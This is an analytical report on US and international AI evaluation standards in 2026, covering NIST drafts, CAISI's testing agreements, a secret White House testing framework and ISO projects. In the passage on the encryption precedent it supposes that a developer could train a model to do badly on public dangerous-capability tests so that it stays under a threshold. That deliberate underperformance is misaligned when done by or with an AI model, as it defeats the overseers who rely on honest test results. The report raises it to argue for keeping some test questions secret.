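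NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores its answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026, and NIST took comments until the end of March. The draft has three parts: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST called the practices preliminary and asked readers which were already established and which were only emerging.

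Like the auditing standards for accountants, 800-2 covers how to do the work. An auditor might use it to question a developer's report that gives a biology score without explaining why the benchmark suits the threat. If the developer had promised to follow 800-2, the auditor could also check whether it did. But a developer could follow every practice and still release a model that it reports gives excellent advice on pathogens.

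NIST AI 200-2, released as a draft in August 2026, has a wider scope. It introduces the "TEVV-Athlon", a method for organisations to design their own assessments of any kind of AI system. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026) describes "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the names of the four stages. A bank that was assessing speech-recognition software might go through them like this:

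1. Articulate and organise. The bank decides that it wants to know whether all its customers can use the telephone line.
2. Define and construct. It chooses to measure errors by accent and the number of callers who give up, then designs a replay of recorded calls and a trial with real customers.
3. Apply and measure. It runs both exercises and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It considers what the results mean for its decision, including what they leave out, such as callers with a speech impairment.

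The American National Standards Institute, the private body that coordinates US standards work, presents the framework as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations (*NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks this is its main strength, because companies get good at proving that they completed an assessment, which does not show that they assessed the right risk. The draft also warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

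That warning is fair, and the bank would probably learn more from an exercise built around its own customers than from a standard test. But another bank could choose different measures for the same software, so the framework does not resolve PwC and BSA's complaint that audits are hard to compare.

NIST released the newest guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 as draft SP 2400-801, which is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the name President Trump gave AI in a September order (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026).

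| Document | Status in late 2026 | Subject | Could an auditor fail anyone against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation zero draft | Full draft, July 2026 | What to publish about models and datasets | No |
| TEVV zero draft | Outline at the end of July | How to plan and carry out an evaluation | Not yet; perhaps for poor process if it becomes a standard with requirements |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Drafts of July 2024 and January 2025 | Managing misuse of foundation models | No |
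| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Running automated benchmarks | No, unless an evaluator has promised to follow it |
| NIST AI 200-2 | Draft, August 2026 | Designing an assessment for one's own needs | No |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Draft, November 2026 | Evaluating uplift | No |

### The laboratory, the centre and the consortium

Two parts of NIST do most of this work. The older one, the Information Technology Laboratory, produced the AI Risk Management Framework, runs the Zero Drafts project and coordinates federal agencies' contributions to AI standards. It also runs its own evaluations, including a contest between programs that generate text or images and programs that try to detect the generated content.

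In July 2026 NIST added a programme called the AI Technology Evaluation. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen, so keeping the data private should make the grades harder to inflate. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*.

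The other part is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present role in June 2025. NIST's latest announcements call it CAISSI, to match the President's new terminology. It tests the most advanced American and foreign models, mainly for general ability and national security risks. It also chairs a task force on testing for those risks, which includes the National Security Agency and the energy and homeland security departments.

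CAISI's access to American models depends on voluntary agreements. According to NIST, these give its staff privileged access to models before and after release. Developers waive their usual terms of service so that testers can try to bypass the safeguards. CAISI shares the results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to improve its safeguards.

Such tests can examine parts of a system that ordinary customers never see, but they are not audits against stated criteria. A developer that receives a worrying result can fix the problem, dispute the result or release the model anyway, and its customers may never hear about the result.

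Other agreements bring in outside evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and RAND. Under one agreement, the AI company Scale published DualChem in October 2026, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from that partnership. Agencies that use it will still have to decide which score is too high.

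The NIST AI Consortium is a research partnership between the agency and companies, universities and non-profits. More than 200 organisations joined at its launch, and there were over 290 by March 2026. NIST reorganised it in May, after the White House had asked the consortium in its 2025 AI Action Plan to help establish new ways of measuring AI. Members supply comments and expertise for projects such as the Zero Drafts, but their agreement does not make a document a consensus standard.

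CAISI's independence has become a concern. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The centre did release its draft on uplift about two weeks later, but guidance on how to test is a poor substitute for the government's own test results. Evaluators who report to politicians may also find it harder to publish an unwelcome result about a company the administration favours.

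### The classified benchmark and the unpublished framework

Anyone can read and comment on NIST's drafts, but the administration has not allowed this for the classified cyber benchmark or the voluntary review framework under the executive order of 2 June 2026.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final. It did not release the document, disclose the testing metrics or say when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government sent it 132 pages, almost all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement on producing records, but the administration later declined to hand over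 key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In their coalition letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and its 27 co-signatories ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details, though they accept that security may justify withholding some parts. They argue that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing its own rules. The signatories range from the progressive Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute.

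Jake Taylor, who helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023 and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, wants a public set of tests alongside the classified one. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) proposes starting with biodefence, child safety and the origin of synthetic material, where the consortium already has active groups. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to show what was checked, how, and with what uncertainty. Taylor cites cryptography as a precedent, since NIST has run a validation programme for cryptographic products since 1995 and used an open process to choose algorithms that resist quantum computers.

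The encryption precedent is only partly convincing. A good encryption algorithm stays secure when everyone knows how it works, but a test of an AI model can lose its value once the questions are public. A developer that wanted its model to stay under a dangerous-capability threshold could train the model to do badly on those questions. This is a reason to keep some test questions secret, but not to hide who runs the review or what happens to a model that crosses the threshold.

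The secrecy prevents private auditors from using the benchmark as a criterion, and a reader told that a model had stayed below the threshold could not know what that meant. Taylor also rejects an alternative from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested that the leading developers fund a standards body to test models they volunteer. Such a body might publish its criteria and update them quickly, but its money would come from the companies it tests.

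### Work between governments and at ISO

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in San Diego in December 2025 with people from industry and other technical organisations. By mid-February they had published a list of practices and open questions on automated evaluation, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

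Two months is very fast, and the network followed the list with its best-practice document for evaluators in July. It can move fast partly because it involves few governments and commits them to little. NIST called the consensus preliminary and said that CAISI would use the discussions to advocate for American interests. Still, if the network's members converge on the same methods, a developer could face one set of tests instead of ten, and a later ISO committee would have fewer disagreements to resolve.

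The formal international work takes place in SC 42, the joint committee behind ISO/IEC 42001. A private American committee, INCITS/AI, represents the United States there and would receive the TEVV zero draft. Several SC 42 projects that NIST was contributing to in March 2026 bear directly on audits:

- The ISO/IEC 42119 series is about testing AI, and two of its parts deal with red-teaming. A shared definition would be useful, because people in AI use "red-teaming" in ways that conflict with each other and with other fields.
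- ISO/IEC 4213 covers performance metrics for systems that classify things, estimate quantities, sort items into groups or make recommendations. It could help two auditors of a résumé screener calculate the same figure.
- ISO/IEC 42007 concerns schemes for assessing whether AI conforms to stated requirements, which is the foundation of any certificate for a product.
- ISO/IEC 25870 sets a format for incident reports. With comparable reports, researchers could begin to check whether certified systems fail less often than others.

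The last of these may matter most in the long run, because nobody can compare incident rates while every organisation records incidents differently.

### Methods without limits

Nearly all this work standardises how to test AI systems, and hardly any of it sets limits on what results are acceptable. The gap is partly deliberate, because NIST is a measurement agency. Similarly, American police measure drivers' breath with devices that meet federal specifications, but each state sets its own alcohol limit, and Utah's is lower than the others'. For AI, people are working on the tests, but legislators have mostly not set limits.

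When a measurement is poor, regulators should agree on how to measure before they set a limit. Suppose three developers each run an uplift trial, one with undergraduates, one with laboratory technicians and one with people who have used AI every day for a year. A regulator that set a ten-point limit would in effect hold each developer to a different rule. If guidance such as SP 2400-801 led them to recruit similar people and train them similarly, the limit would mean roughly the same thing for each developer.

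The danger is that no one ever sets a numerical limit. The TEVV outline and the TEVV-Athlon both tell organisations to start from their own objectives, and a company that has invested in measuring itself against those objectives has little reason to ask for stricter ones. A public authority could prevent this by announcing in advance that it will set a limit once a method is ready and what evidence it will want.

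The gap is wider for uses than for dangerous capabilities. NIST began its sector work with manufacturing and cybersecurity, and in March 2026 it was planning discussions on health care, education and finance, but not hiring. The stated aims were mainly to remove barriers to AI adoption and to measure productivity gains. NIST has nothing under way that would give auditors a replacement for the four-fifths rule if the EEOC withdraws it.

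### Speed, balance and the cost of taking part

Guidelines are easy to change for the same reason they are quick to write. The AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its Risk Management Framework, and NIST listed a revised framework among its coming work. An employer that had built its bias checks around the framework could find that the advice had changed because of an election. An administration would find it much harder to rewrite an ISO standard, because it would need other countries' votes.

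The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the flexibility of voluntary standards in its comments on the TEVV outline, but an applicant who is rejected or a caller who is misheard needs some fixed requirement to hold the company to.

Fast processes also differ in how fairly they treat objections. Comments on the Zero Drafts become part of the public record, so a civil-rights group can see what a software vendor asked for and reply. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments on 800-2, although someone could request them. Under US policy, participants in a consensus process should be able to see each other's objections. NIST could make this possible for its guidelines, with almost no delay, by posting the comments it receives.

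The Zero Drafts make it cheaper to take part at the beginning. Anyone can download an outline for free and email comments, whereas serving on an ISO committee for three years requires an employer willing to pay for the time. A large developer can assign someone to every relevant committee, while a small disability-rights group may manage one meeting. Emailing comments is an improvement for such a group, but the comments carry no vote, and the group loses its influence once NIST hands over the draft. NIST itself expects to have no more say over the finished standard than any other contributor.

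NIST's drafts are free, but ISO normally charges for its published standards, and Goodman found that these costs add up. A job applicant could therefore read and criticise a draft for free, then have to pay to find out what the committee had changed. Without delaying the committee, NIST could keep its last version online, and governments could pay ISO to make any standard that the law relies on free to read.
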